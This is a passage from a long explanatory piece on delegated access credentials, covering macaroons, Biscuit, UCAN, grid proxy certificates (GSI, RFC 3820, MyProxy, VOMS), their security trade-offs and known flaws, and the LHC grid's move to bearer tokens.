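The chain doesn't record who added each restriction. If files go missing, the token shows that someone limited it to budget.xlsx, but not that service A did so or that B made the request. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief who copies it from B can use it until 15:00. A designer who wants to know the caller has to add a restriction that requires the caller to identify itself.

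### What the single secret costs

The file store needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can make one with any permissions. If Maria's archive moved to another company's server, that company could verify her macaroon only if the store handed over K, which would also let the company forge tokens for every folder that K protects. An SPKI server avoids this problem because it needs only public keys. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons have no real advantage over systems like SPKI/SDSI except efficiency and ease of adoption.

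Fly.io, a company that hosts applications, calls itself the internet's largest user of macaroons. Its article *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) describes how it stores the secret root keys used to verify them. The company keeps these keys, one per customer organisation, away from its main systems in a small dedicated service on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. Verifying a token can require a call across an ocean, which Fly.io dislikes because connections can fail.

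Caching removes most of those calls, so more than 98 per cent of checks never reach the central service. A machine that has verified one macaroon can check any narrower one made from it, because it can compute the rest of the chain from the value it already has.

The central service can cancel a macaroon, and every token derived from it, simply by blacklisting the random number the macaroon starts with. Caches make cancellation harder, so machines regularly check with the service for cancelled tokens. A machine that loses contact for too long discards its whole cache.

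Fly.io's customers can narrow their own tokens and even email them to partners, but mostly they don't. The company's engineers use the feature far more, for instance to lock a token to one machine so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that faster cryptography alone would not have brought SPKI many ordinary users. Infrastructure engineers might have been a better audience.

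Macaroons have the same problem with standards as SPKI. In slides on reasons not to use macaroons, Madden (2024) notes that they have no standard and that few people like the library used in place of one.

### Biscuit and UCAN: back to public keys

Replacing the keyed hashes with signatures removes the need to share K. Birgisson and colleagues outlined such a variant themselves, and the Biscuit token format is built on this principle.

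The issuer of a Biscuit signs a first block that includes a fresh public key, and gives the holder the token and the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder generates another key pair, writes a new block containing the restriction and the new public key, and signs it with the first private key. The holder then passes on the extended token with only the new private key. The next party can't remove the restriction, because that would require the private key the holder kept. Any server that knows the issuer's public key can check the whole chain.

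Each restriction adds a signature and a key to a Biscuit, whereas a macaroon carries a single hash value however long it gets. A Biscuit is still a bearer token, since the private key needed to extend it travels with it. Its restrictions can express more than simple comparisons. Ptacek (2021), in *API Tokens*, describes Biscuits as tokens that embed programs in Datalog, a small logic language, to decide whether an operation is allowed, a description Willison (2021) cites in *25th August 2021*. Ptacek wrote the survey, which also covers macaroons, while designing Fly.io's permissions, and the company chose macaroons.

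UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) is closer to SPKI. Every party has its own key pair, and each token, like an SPKI certificate, names a granting key, a receiving key, a permission and an expiry time. Each token also points to the earlier token that gave the granting party its authority, so the relying party can follow the links back to the resource owner's key. Unlike a macaroon or a Biscuit, a UCAN token is not a bearer token.

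It is unclear how widely organisations use Biscuit or UCAN in production. UCAN brings back both hurdles that Wang and colleagues named. Key pairs are less of an obstacle now because phones and browsers routinely generate and store them, but somebody still has to collect the whole chain and present it.

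## How did proxy certificates let a grid job act for a scientist?

Chains of certificates that holders sign for one another were widely used in one field, grid computing. A grid pools computers and storage from many universities and laboratories for scientists to share, while each site keeps control of its own machines. In 1997 the Globus project, which built grid software, introduced the Grid Security Infrastructure (GSI) to identify users and pass on their authority. By 2004 GSI was the dominant security system for grids worldwide, according to Tuecke and colleagues, some of whom had helped build it.

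In *A Security Architecture for Computational Grids*, Foster, Kesselman and colleagues describe a physicist (Ana, say) who hears of a new data set. She starts an analysis program at the site that holds the data. The program turns out to need a simulation for comparison, so it contacts a broker, a service at another site that looks for idle computers. The broker starts the simulation at two more sites, and the computers there read their parameters from a file store at another site. Ana did not choose those computers and may never have heard of them.

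These sites need evidence that the requests come from Ana. She can supply it using her private key, which her computer keeps encrypted until she types a passphrase. But the work may run for days or weeks, and she will be offline for much of that time. If she copied the key to the broker, anyone who broke into the broker could pose as her until the certification authority revoked her certificate. Her own software could keep the passphrase in memory, but the computer might write it to disk, where an intruder could find it.

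### Why the designers chose certificates

Kerberos, the login system that many of the sites already ran, was an obvious candidate. *A National-Scale Authentication Infrastructure* (Butler, Welch and colleagues, 2000) describes an attempt to spread it among some 50 American universities and laboratories that shared supercomputers, which failed for technical, financial and political reasons. Kerberos requires whole organisations to agree to accept each other's users, though often only a few people at each one used the grid. SSH needed no such agreements, but each user had to copy a public key to every site.

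With X.509 certificates, a single department could install the public key of another organisation's certification authority and accept the users that authority had certified. The rest of its university did not have to agree, and the other organisation did not have to trust the department in return.

Ordinary certificates suited people and permanent servers, but not the programs that a job starts while it runs. The certification authorities of the European DataGrid, an early grid across Europe, required applicants to appear in person with photographic identification (Astalos, Cecchini and colleagues, 2005, *International Grid CA Interworking, Peer Review and Policy Management*). A newly started simulation cannot do that, and it may finish before anyone could process the paperwork. GSI therefore let Ana vouch for her own programs with proxy certificates, which are short-lived certificates that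 she signs with her key or with the key of another proxy.

### Logging in once

On Ana's own computer, GSI uses her long-term key once and a temporary key for the rest of the day. Welch, Foster and colleagues, in *X.509 Proxy Certificates for Dynamic Delegation*, describe three steps, which a single program carries out:

1. The program generates a new key pair.
2. Ana types her passphrase, and the program signs a certificate for the new public key with her long-term private key. That key can then stay locked. If it is on a smart card, she can remove the card.
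3. The program saves the new certificate and the new private key in a file.

The temporary key is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so Ana's programs can use it without prompting her. An intruder who takes over her account can use it too. The designers accepted this risk because the proxy soon expires. GSI's default lifetime was eight hours, and *Authentication and Authorization Mechanisms for Multi-Domain Grid Environments* (Cornwall, Jensen and colleagues, 2004) gives 12 hours as typical for the European DataGrid. There was no working way to revoke a proxy, but a thief could not gain time by signing another one, because every certificate in a chain has to be in date. After a theft, Ana can keep her long-term key and does not have to apply for a new certificate.

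### Passing authority to another machine

The broker runs elsewhere, so it can't use the proxy on Ana's laptop. In the design of Foster and colleagues, a remote process that needed another computer had to ask a program on Ana's side to request it. They saw two drawbacks to letting remote processes make such requests themselves. Ana would have to write rules into each process to cover every case, and an intruder at one site could start fraudulent jobs in her name. But they admitted that sending every request through one program would not scale. By 2000, as Butler and colleagues describe, a remote process could use its own proxy to start work at another site.

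The broker gets its proxy much as service B got its credential from service A in Maria's example. Welch and colleagues set out the full exchange:

1. The laptop connects to the broker and identifies itself with Ana's proxy. The broker identifies itself with its own certificate. The connection uses SSL, the protocol behind secure web pages (its modern versions are called TLS), so nobody can alter the messages on the way.
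2. The laptop asks to delegate, and the broker generates a new key pair.
3. The broker puts the new public key in a signed request and sends it to the laptop.
4. The laptop signs a proxy certificate for that key, using the private key of Ana's existing proxy, and fills in any limits.
5. The laptop sends the certificate back, and the broker saves it in a file with the new private key.

No private key is sent, so an eavesdropper would see only a public key and a certificate. The connection therefore needs protection against tampering but not encryption. After Ana closes her laptop, the broker can repeat these steps with a job it starts, and the job can do the same with a file-transfer service.

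The broker already has a key pair, which it uses to identify itself in step 1. It makes a separate pair for Ana because it serves many people at once, and with a shared key one user's job could use another user's authority. Deleting the key it made for Ana also ends her delegation to the broker, although proxies the broker has already signed with that key keep working until they expire.

Generating all these keys took a lot of computing. On a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, Welch and colleagues measured an average of 1.348 seconds of processor time for a 2,048-bit key and 0.176 seconds for a 1,024-bit key. About 45 delegations a minute at the longer length would have kept the processor fully busy, so an attacker could disable a broker by repeatedly asking to delegate to it. Tuecke and colleagues advise services to identify the requester before generating a key, which at least prevents anonymous attacks,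 and to keep records that would reveal repeated requests.

Special encryption hardware did not speed up key generation, because its designers had assumed that people rarely generate keys. Shorter keys seemed adequate for a credential that lasts only hours, and version 3.0 of the Globus Toolkit used them. But Welch and colleagues warn that an eavesdropper can record a file transfer and keep attacking the key long after the proxy has expired, when the data may still be sensitive.

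### Names and limits

A proxy certificate uses the ordinary X.509 format with some extra rules. The most important rule is that the subject's name must be the issuer's name plus exactly one new component. GSI uses a fingerprint of the new public key for this component, so two proxies are very unlikely to share a name. If Ana's own certificate names "Ana Costa", the proxy on her laptop might be "Ana Costa / 7041" and the broker's "Ana Costa / 7041 / 2296".

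The rule makes it reasonably safe for ordinary users to sign certificates. X.509 normally reserves that power for certification authorities, because anyone else who had it could make a certificate in a colleague's name. Astalos and colleagues note that GSI deliberately violates the normal checks by accepting certificates that users have signed. But Ana can create only names that begin with her own, so someone who steals her proxy cannot use it to make one for Bob. SDSI similarly lets each key's owner define names only under that key.

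Every proxy must also carry an X.509 extension, a block of data in the certificate, called ProxyCertInfo, which identifies it as a proxy. This extension is always marked critical, which means that software must reject the certificate if it cannot process the extension. A program that does not support proxies will therefore not accept one as an ordinary certificate.

ProxyCertInfo contains a policy on which of the issuer's rights the holder receives (in practice, usually all of them). It can also contain a path length, the maximum number of further proxies that may follow in the chain. A path length of zero forbids the holder to sign any, and omitting the field sets no limit. SPKI's designers dropped this kind of number in favour of a flag.

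Tuecke and colleagues give one case in which the path length is useful. A service that starts jobs may refuse any request that does not come with a proxy for the new job. If the proxy that Ana's simulation holds has a path length of zero, a thief who steals it cannot delegate to such a service, and so cannot use it to start more jobs there.

### Checking a chain

Suppose the transfer service asks a storage server for Ana's data. It presents her own certificate and four proxies, which belong to her laptop, the broker, the job and the transfer service. The server first checks Ana's certificate in the usual way, back to a certification authority that it trusts. It notes her name and public key, which it expects to find behind the next certificate, and sets a counter to the number of proxies, four. The algorithm of Tuecke and colleagues then handles each proxy in turn:

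1. The signature must fit the expected key, and the certificate must be in date.
2. The issuer must have the expected name, and the subject must have that name plus one component.
3. The certificate must contain ProxyCertInfo. If its path length is lower than the counter, the server reduces the counter to that number.
4. The server adds the policy to a list, which it will need when it decides what to allow.
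5. If another proxy follows, the counter must be above zero. The server subtracts one, and the name and key in this certificate become the ones that it expects next.

Here is the calculation if Ana's laptop gave the broker a path length of 2:

| Holder of the proxy | Subject name | Whose key signed it | Path length | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Ana Costa / 7041 | Ana | None | 3 |
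| Broker | Ana Costa / 7041 / 2296 | Laptop | 2 | 1 |
| Job | Ana Costa / 7041 / 2296 / 8835 | Broker | 5 | 0 |
| Transfer service | Ana Costa / 7041 / 2296 / 8835 / 5120 | Job | None | End of chain |

The server accepts the chain because the laptop allowed two proxies after the broker's, and there are exactly two. The broker wrote a 5 into the job's proxy, but this had no effect because the counter was already down to 1. If the laptop had allowed only one, the counter would have been at zero when the server reached the job's proxy, and the check would have failed there because another proxy follows.

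Opening the connection also takes proof of possession of the last certificate's private key, so a copy of the chain alone is useless.

The names show that the authority began with Ana and passed through four proxies, but not that 2296 is the broker. A site can still count the hops, and Tuecke and colleagues suggest that a highly secure one might refuse proxies altogether or accept only a single level.

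To decide on the request, the server looks up the name from Ana's own certificate in a map file. The site controls this text file, which pairs each grid user with a local account. The site's usual rules for that account then apply, along with any limits in the proxies' policies.

Existing software needed little change to support proxies, because SSL already sends a chain of certificates when a connection opens. Developers had to add the checks on proxies and make servers use the name from Ana's own certificate instead of the name from the last certificate in the chain. Tuecke and colleagues compare this with attribute certificates, another X.509 format. Ana would have used one to sign a statement granting rights to the broker, but every protocol and server would have had to support the new format. She would also have had to know in advance who would take part, because only her long-term key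 could sign the statements. Welch and colleagues think people could reasonably prefer either method, and include "religion" among the factors that might decide it.

### MyProxy: fetching a proxy with a password

Many scientists wanted to use the grid through web portals, sometimes from a computer that did not have their keys. A browser could prove Ana's identity with her certificate, but it could not sign a proxy, so the portal could not act for her. Novotny, Tuecke and Welch report in *An Online Credential Repository for the Grid* that some portals had therefore kept copies of their users' long-term keys. Their alternative, MyProxy, is a server that holds proxies for later use.

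Before Ana travels, she delegates a proxy to the MyProxy server and chooses a user name and passphrase. This proxy lasts a week by default. At an airport kiosk, she opens the portal and types the name and passphrase. The portal sends them to MyProxy and identifies itself with its own certificate. MyProxy then delegates a new proxy to the portal, normally for a few hours. When Ana logs out, the portal deletes its proxy.

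A store of everyone's proxies is an obvious target for attackers. MyProxy encrypts each proxy with its owner's passphrase, so an intruder has to crack them one by one or wait for the owners to log in. It also gives proxies only to portals on a list, so a stolen passphrase is not enough by itself. An intruder inside a listed portal could still collect passphrases as people typed them, and Novotny and colleagues suggest one-time passwords so that stolen ones can't be reused.

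MyProxy also helped when jobs outlasted their proxies, which happened often because a job could wait in a queue for longer than a proxy lasted. Cornwall and colleagues describe a renewal service in the European DataGrid. Users left proxies valid for a few weeks on the MyProxy server, and the renewal service fetched a fresh one for each job before the old one expired. The service had to show that it held an older proxy from the same user. This weakened the protection of short lifetimes, because an intruder who controlled the renewal service could have kept renewing a job's proxy for weeks.

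According to the Grid Community Forum, later versions of MyProxy include a certification authority, so users can log in and receive a new certificate from the server. These users depend on a central issuer at login, but they can still sign proxies without it.

### VOMS: adding group membership

The map files worked well for a few dozen users. Alfieri, Cecchini and colleagues wrote *Managing Dynamic User Communities in a Grid of Autonomous Resources* while preparing for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, whose collaborations would link more than 10,000 users with 1,000 sites. As a stopgap, each collaboration published a list of its members, and every site downloaded it about once a day to rebuild its map file. A new member had to wait for the next download. The lists showed only who belonged, so a collaboration could not give its administrators more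 rights than its students.

With the Virtual Organization Membership Service (VOMS), users carry this information themselves. When Ana logs in, her software contacts her collaboration's VOMS server, which looks up her groups and roles and signs a statement listing them. Her software puts the statement in her new proxy. She can choose which roles to include, and someone who belongs to two collaborations can include statements from both. The statement travels with the chain, so the broker and the job can present it too.

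The designers made the VOMS statement a non-critical extension, so a site that had not upgraded could ignore it and treat the certificate as a plain proxy. Globus's rival system, the Community Authorization Service, issued proxies in its own name, so existing services would have needed changes to work out who the user was. It also recorded permissions, whereas VOMS recorded groups and roles. Alfieri and colleagues objected that recording permissions took decisions away from the people who ran the machines. With VOMS, a site could give each group whatever rights it liked and still ban Ana personally.

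An intruder who took over a VOMS server could issue false statements, but each would work only inside a proxy that a real user had signed. The intruder would therefore also need a user's key or the help of a dishonest user.

### How widely scientists used it

In 1998 Foster and colleagues reported GSI running at about 20 sites in four countries. Two years later Butler and colleagues counted more than 80 sites. According to Astalos and colleagues, the certification authorities behind the European DataGrid and its partners had issued 12,167 certificates to users, computers and services by April 2004, and 6,868 were still valid. By 2009 there were 77 accredited grid authorities worldwide, according to Nikhef (2009), the Dutch institute for subatomic physics. ESnet's *trust on the grid goes global* describes how American and Asian grids also relied on these authorities.

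EGEE, the successor to the European DataGrid, identified users in the same way. According to KIT (2010), a German university that took part, EGEE served more than 10,000 scientists in 15 disciplines when it closed in 2010, and ran 15 million programs a month at 315 computing centres in 52 countries. EGEE's own closing summary gives a figure of about 13 million jobs a month. Nobody could count the proxies, because no central server issued them. But Cornwall and colleagues describe every job in the European DataGrid as arriving with a delegated proxy, so if EGEE worked the same way, its users and services were signing at least 13 million proxies a month.

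The LHC's grid was the largest user. Bockelman, Ceccanti and colleagues (2020), in *WLCG Authorisation from X.509 to Tokens*, write that the grid adopted the Globus Toolkit in the early 2000s, when there was no mature alternative. It now has about 1.4 million processor cores at more than 170 sites and runs over two million tasks a day for more than 12,000 physicists, according to CERN's *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG)*.

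These are large amounts of computing for few people, nearly all of them scientists. *CMS Token Transition* (2025), from one of the LHC experiments, finds that X.509 user certificates never gained much acceptance outside particle physics. EGEE's 15 disciplines suggest that this understates their use in other sciences, but there is little sign of their use outside research. The LHC experiments are now replacing them with tokens.

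## Why did most proxy certificates carry the user's full rights?

Ana's laptop normally delegated all of her rights on the grid to the broker. The broker passed them all to the job, and the job passed them all to the transfer service. But RFC 3820, the 2004 standard by Tuecke and colleagues, lets the signer of a proxy limit what the holder may do, in case an attacker takes over a machine such as the one that runs the transfer service. That service's proxy could instead allow only reading the source files and writing the destination files.

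Few people used these limits, partly because they came late. Grids had been using proxies since 1997. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Engert and colleagues, 2002), an early draft of the standard, includes a log of its changes. The first version, from February 2001, used the name "Impersonation Certificate" and had no field for restrictions. A July 2001 revision added one and dropped the name in response to reviewers. By then sites had about four years' worth of software that expected a proxy to carry full rights.

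### Three kinds of proxy

Every RFC 3820 proxy has a policy field. It contains a number that identifies a policy language and, for some languages, a text written in that language. There are three kinds of proxy:

- An inherit-all proxy has all the rights of its signer.
- An independent proxy inherits nothing. Its holder can do only what somebody grants to the proxy's own name.
- A restricted proxy inherits only the rights that its policy allows.

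All software that accepts proxies must recognise the numbers for inherit-all and independent. The standard doesn't specify a policy language for restricted proxies. Several languages already existed, including KeyNote, but Welch and colleagues thought that choosing one would probably have delayed the standard considerably. Signers could use any language, as long as they had some other way of knowing that the relying party understood it.

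In the standard's example, Steve may read and write files A and B on a file server. He signs a proxy with a policy that allows only files A and C. An authority that the server trusts then gives the proxy the right to read file D.

| File | Steve may use it | Steve's policy allows it | The authority grants it | The proxy may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
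| C | No | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In symbols, with ∪ for "either" and ∩ for "both", the calculation is:

proxy's rights = rights granted to the proxy ∪ (signer's rights ∩ policy)

The part in brackets is the same kind of intersection that SPKI uses, so Steve can't give away file C by writing it into a policy. But the proxy can still have a right that Steve lacks, because someone else granted it access to file D, and attenuation applies only to rights that pass along the chain.

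For those inherited rights, the relying party works backwards from the last proxy. It may allow a request only if these conditions hold:

1. It understands the proxy's policy, and the policy allows the request.
2. If the user's own certificate signed the proxy, the relying party's local rules let that user make the request.
3. If another proxy signed it, either the local rules let that other proxy make the request, or the other proxy inherited the right. To find out whether it did, the relying party applies the same three conditions to it.

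Suppose Steve's proxy signs a second proxy for a job, with a policy that allows only reading. When the job asks to read file A, the server checks the job's policy, then the policy of Steve's proxy, and both allow it. Steve's certificate signed his proxy, and the server's rules let Steve read file A, so the job can too. A request to write to file A would fail at the job's own policy. When a check fails, the server must either refuse the request or decide as if the chain had not been presented.

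### Why the software could not accept restrictions

Condition 1 is the difficult one, because the security library checks the chain when a connection opens, before the other side has asked for anything. The library can verify signatures and dates then, but it can't check whether a policy allows a request that nobody has made yet. Only the application, such as the storage server's own program, will see the request, so the library has to leave the policy to the application.

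The library that checked a proxy certificate could not determine whether the application would enforce the proxy's limits. Suppose Ana gives a job a proxy that only allows reading, but the storage program checks only the user's name. If the library accepts the proxy and returns the name "Ana Costa", the program will let the job delete her files. Welch and colleagues concluded that a library could not safely accept a restricted proxy without some assurance that other software would enforce the limits. RFC 3820 requires the same caution.

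This rule is right for security, but it made restricted proxies unattractive because they would fail at every service that nobody had updated, while full proxies worked everywhere. Welch and colleagues tried to fix this by extending the interface between library and application so that an application could declare which policies it could enforce. Developers would have had to update each application separately, and Welch and colleagues reported that they had not used restricted proxies much. They described GSI as intended mainly for proxies that delegate everything.

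Independent proxies ran into trouble as well. Their rights had to come from separate signed statements, which TLS could not carry, so every application protocol would have needed its own way of sending them. Many sites also had no means of enforcing anything finer than membership of a group. (VOMS avoided the transport problem by putting its statements inside the proxy, though it used them to describe Ana, not to narrow what her job could do.)

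Even with perfect software, someone would have had to write the policies. Ana did not choose the computers that ran her simulation, and she may not have known which files it would need. In their 2002 draft, Tuecke and colleagues acknowledged that listing restrictions is often cumbersome and may be impossible to do in advance. They proposed groups as a simpler tool. Ana could have put the tasks of one computation in a group, which would have let them connect to one another but not to her unrelated file transfer. The standard did not include groups.

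Macaroons have a similar rule. A file store must reject a request if it doesn't recognise a restriction in the macaroon. This causes less trouble with macaroons because the store issues them and can decide what restrictions look like. On the grid, users signed the proxies, and several hundred sites had to understand them.

### Limited proxies

One restricted form, the limited proxy, did become common, probably because it needed no policy language. It carries the user's rights, but services that start processes generally refuse it, according to the Grid Community Forum's manual. Only those services have to check for it, so storage servers can treat it like any other proxy.

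Limited proxies are older than the policy field. In the earliest Globus format, a limited proxy was one whose name ended in "limited proxy" instead of "proxy". Apart from the name, a proxy in this format looks like an ordinary certificate, so it has no policy field. Levitte (2016), in *OpenSSL doesn't recognise pre-rfc3820 proxy certs*, passed on reports that grids were still using this format and a later draft format 12 years after the standard came out.

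Some software uses limited proxies by default. In the Globus system for running jobs, according to the Grid Community Forum, the program that manages a job at a site receives a limited proxy, which it uses to reach files and to authenticate signals such as a cancellation. HTCondor, a system that schedules scientific jobs, also delegates limited proxies to jobs unless an administrator changes the setting, according to its manual, *Security Configuration Options*.

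If an intruder breaks into the computer that runs Ana's simulation, a limited proxy stops them from starting jobs at other sites in her name, but they can still read, overwrite or delete every file she can reach. That is most of the harm an intruder could do to a physicist, whose data may have taken years to produce. Unlike a path length of zero, a limited proxy also lets its holder sign further proxies, for example for a transfer service.

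Finer restrictions seem to have stayed rare. The Globus command that scientists run to log in, `grid-proxy-init`, has options for creating an independent proxy and for adding a policy from a file. By default, it creates a proxy with full rights and no limit on how many more times those rights can be delegated. The companion command that displays a proxy's details labels this type "impersonation". The bearer tokens that the LHC experiments are now adopting can list the permitted actions.

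### No revocation, and longer lifetimes

RFC 3820 defines no mechanism for revoking proxies, but it suggests that a user could put the address of a revocation list or a checking service in each proxy she signs. Ana would then need a server that stayed up while her laptop was off, and every site would have to consult it. Welch and colleagues knew of no implementation of this, but they did not think the problem was pressing, because a stolen proxy would expire within hours.

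This argument depends on proxies being short-lived, but their default lifetime has grown. It was eight hours in 2004, and the Grid Community Forum's manual now gives 12. By default, HTCondor limits the proxies it delegates to jobs to one day and replaces them after a quarter of that time. With those settings, a thief who copies a job's proxy can use it for 18 to 24 hours. A thief who stays on the machine gets a fresh proxy about every six hours for as long as the job runs and the original proxy lasts.

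Administrators can remove the one-day limit by setting it to zero, and the job's proxy then lasts as long as the proxy it came from. CERN's instructions for computers that serve ALICE, one of the LHC experiments, once included this setting, though a later revision appears to have deleted it.

Delegation can also be switched off, and HTCondor then copies the user's proxy to the job, including the private key. Alexandre (2025), in *X509 error*, a message to HTCondor's user mailing list, reports that this solved a problem in which a new version of OpenSSL was apparently rejecting HTCondor's requests for signatures. A developer had suggested the change. Copying was a sensible way to get the jobs running, but it also bypassed the limits, since the job holds the user's own proxy, with the same rights and expiry time.

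After a theft, the only options left are for the certification authority to revoke Ana's own certificate, which invalidates every chain that starts from it, or for each site to ban her name. Either way, Ana loses access along with the thief.

### Who handled the proxy?

RFC 3820 left out a record of earlier holders because people disagreed about how much detail the record should contain. Some wanted only the names of the parties that gave and received each proxy. Others also wanted the full details of the proxy and a signed statement from the receiver accepting it.

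The 2002 draft had included a record of the more detailed kind. The broker would have used its own certificate, not Ana's proxy, to sign a summary of the proxy that it was about to receive. Anyone checking the chain could then have seen that the broker had agreed to take part. (The authors also discussed recording internet addresses, but those are easy to fake, and two computers may not agree on what the address is.)

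According to the draft, even this record would miss a thief. If somebody copied the broker's proxy and private key and used them to delegate to a transfer service, the record would name the broker and the transfer service as receivers, but not the thief. Alternatively, each signer could also sign with their own certificate, which would identify whoever used a proxy to make the next one. But this would leave out the receivers, so a site could not see whom the proxy was originally meant for. A full account would need both, which would make chains longer and add signatures to check.

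### Two proxies with the same name and key

The chain check identifies the signer of each proxy only by name and public key. Ana's laptop might sign two proxies for the broker with the same name and key, one for reading until noon and the other for reading and writing until midnight. If the broker then signs an inherit-all proxy for a job, intending it to inherit only the narrower rights, the signature is valid with either of the broker's proxies. A job that obtains the broader certificate, which is not secret, can put it in the chain and gain the right to write.

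In the 2002 draft, each proxy had to contain a copy of the signature on its signer's certificate. The two certificates have different signatures, so the job's proxy would have matched only one of them. RFC 3820 doesn't have this field, but it warns about the problem and concludes that the relying party has to trust everyone who signs proxies to behave properly.

GSI makes an accident unlikely because the receiver normally generates a new key for each delegation. Deliberate misuse is a greater concern when third parties grant rights to a proxy by name, as with Steve's file D. Steve could sign another proxy with the same name for a different party, giving that party the rights granted to the first. An authority that gives rights to a proxy therefore has to trust both its holder and its signer.

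### Flaws in checking

OpenSSL, the open-source library on which GSI is built, has its own code for validating proxies. For years, that code did not enforce the rule that a proxy's name must extend its signer's name. Dukhovni (2016), in *Invalid Proxy Certificates Pass Validation*, looked into an old bug report and found that no release had constrained the names at all. Ana could have signed a proxy called "Bob Silva / 1234", and OpenSSL would have accepted it.

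Whether this let her act as Bob depended on the application. A program that took the name from the proxy would have treated her as Bob, but one that took it from the user's own certificate, as GSI does, would still have identified her as Ana. GSI also added its own code for handling proxies. The flaw may therefore have done little harm on grids.

In June 2016, *OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable update* (Levitte, 2016) added the missing name check. It also fixed a bug in how OpenSSL updated its counter when it encountered a path length, which had kept the limit on further proxies from working properly. Neither Dukhovni nor Levitte mentions an attack that used either bug. Dukhovni wrote that he did not know where people used proxies or what their applications expected, which may explain why the name check took so long.

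OpenSSL limited the danger by rejecting proxies unless a program explicitly allowed them. Levitte chose this default when he added proxy support in about 2005, because proxies could threaten programs that were not expecting them. OpenSSL's guide *proxy certificates* lists impersonation as one of the threats. The signer can freely choose the last component of a proxy's name, so someone with an ordinary certificate could sign a proxy whose name ends in a bank's web address. A program that looked there for the name of a website could mistake the proxy's holder for the bank, even if the name followed all the rules.

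### What a stolen proxy exposes

The designers could answer much of this criticism. A stolen proxy exposes only one user, and only until it expires. Tuecke and colleagues argue that proxies can make the user's long-term key safer, because she rarely has to unlock it. Even a proxy with full rights for 12 hours was clearly better than letting a web portal store that key.

Each proxy acts for only one user, but an intruder who breaks into a broker could collect the proxies of everyone whose jobs it is handling. If those proxies carry full rights, the intruder can do anything that any of those users could do, at every site that accepts them. Restricted proxies would have reduced the damage, but every application at every site would have had to enforce the restrictions.

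## Why is scientific computing replacing proxy certificates with bearer tokens?

Since 2017 the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) has been working to replace proxy certificates with signed bearer tokens. Under the new system, a server run for Ana's experiment would issue every credential, so her laptop would not sign a proxy for the broker. Each credential would list a few permitted actions instead of carrying all her rights. A thief could do much less damage with a stolen credential, but the grid could not run for long without that server.

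### Why the grid is giving up certificates

*WLCG Transition from X.509 to Tokens*, by Dack, Agostini and colleagues, gives ease of use as its first reason for the change. Certificates are unfamiliar to new researchers and still hamper experienced ones, while most people have clicked "Sign in with Google", which relies on the same protocols as the new tokens. Because many web companies use these protocols, standard software libraries support them, and the grid can use those libraries instead of maintaining its own. The paper also describes a privacy problem with personal certificates, which show the user's name to every site.

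Proxies also gave most jobs more access than they needed, because few people restricted them. According to *Token Based Authorisation* by Balci, Short and colleagues, a proxy gave access to all of an experiment's storage.

Meanwhile, the software behind proxies was losing its maintainers. Bockelman (2024) writes in *WLCG Token Transition Update* that he and others behind SciTokens, an early token system, wanted to move away from GSI, as did the Globus developers who had promoted it. The Globus developers ended support for their toolkit, which a community group has since maintained as the Grid Community Toolkit. VOMS, which added group membership to proxies, was also poorly maintained. Nobody adapted its administration software to Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 or later, and its main library went more than three years without a production release.

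HTCondor then dropped GSI. EGI (2023), which coordinates grid sites in Europe, told its members that HTCondor's feature releases had lacked GSI since October 2021, and that support for the last version that included it would end in May 2023. HTCondor can still send a proxy with a job for use elsewhere, and recent versions can accept VOMS proxies over ordinary TLS. But they check those proxies with the neglected VOMS library, which Bockelman doubts is a good basis for a site's security.

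Users had struggled with certificates for two decades, so the loss of software support probably explains the timing better than their complaints do. In a draft timetable by WLCG (2022), job submission is the first task for which tokens would be critical, because HTCondor was dropping GSI.

### What a token contains

A WLCG token is a JSON Web Token, a short piece of structured text with the issuer's signature attached. People from SciTokens, which began around 2018, helped to write the grid's rules for such tokens, the WLCG Common JWT Profiles of 2019. In simplified form, a token for reading simulation data might contain:

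```
issuer      the experiment's token server
audience    the storage server at one site
scope       storage.read:/simulations/A
not before  14:00
expires     14:20
```

The storage server checks the signature with the issuer's public key, and checks that the token is in date and names this server as the audience. It then lets the holder read any file under `/simulations/A` and refuses everything else. It doesn't need to know who the holder is or find a local account for them. Bockelman compares certificates to a passport, which shows who the traveller is, and tokens to a baseball ticket, which entitles whoever holds it to one seat.

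The proxy standard does not define a vocabulary for restrictions, but the WLCG profile defines a small one that includes `storage.read`, `storage.create`, `storage.modify` and `compute.cancel`. Sites had to update their storage software to accept tokens at all, and the update also provided the enforcement that restricted proxies had lacked.

Bearer tokens lack the proof of possession that protected proxies, so a server that receives a token could use it too. The audience field limits this, because a token for one site's storage is useless at another. Bockelman blames much of the problem on careless software that writes tokens into log files. With proxies, some GSI services also ended up with the user's full power, because users' software automatically delegated a proxy to them.

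A holder also can't narrow a token's permissions, as the holder of a macaroon can, because only the issuer has the signing key. Every narrower token requires another request to the issuer.

For this job WLCG chose INDIGO IAM (Identity and Access Management), a program from INFN, Italy's national institute for nuclear physics. CERN runs a separate copy, with its own database, for each experiment. Users log in with their CERN accounts. IAM regularly checks CERN's staff database and blocks anyone whose membership of the experiment has ended, but it cannot recall tokens it has already issued. The first version of the profile therefore recommended a token lifetime of 20 minutes and allowed at most six hours (WLCG, 2020).

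### One file, seven tokens

Suppose that a job for CMS, one of the LHC experiments, produces a file at one site and another site needs a copy. Two more programs take part. Rucio keeps track of the experiment's data and decides where copies should go, and CERN's File Transfer Service (FTS) queues the transfers and starts them. *CMS Token Transition* describes the steps:

1. A storage service called Vault holds a refresh token, a long-lived credential that it can trade at IAM for new access tokens. (Access tokens are the short-lived kind that storage servers accept.)
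2. HTCondor collects access tokens from Vault and sends the job a fresh one before the old one expires.
3. The job uses its token to write the file to its own site's storage.
4. Rucio asks IAM for three access tokens, which allow it to use FTS, read the file at the first site and write it at the second.
5. Rucio sends its request to FTS with these tokens.
6. FTS exchanges the reading and writing tokens at IAM for two refresh tokens, because the request may wait in the queue for hours or days.
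7. When the file's turn comes, FTS uses the refresh tokens to get two new access tokens. It passes them to the storage servers, which copy the file directly between them.

Steps 4 to 7 require seven tokens: Rucio's three, two refresh tokens and two new access tokens. Under the old system, FTS held a delegated proxy and could use it until it expired, without contacting an issuer.

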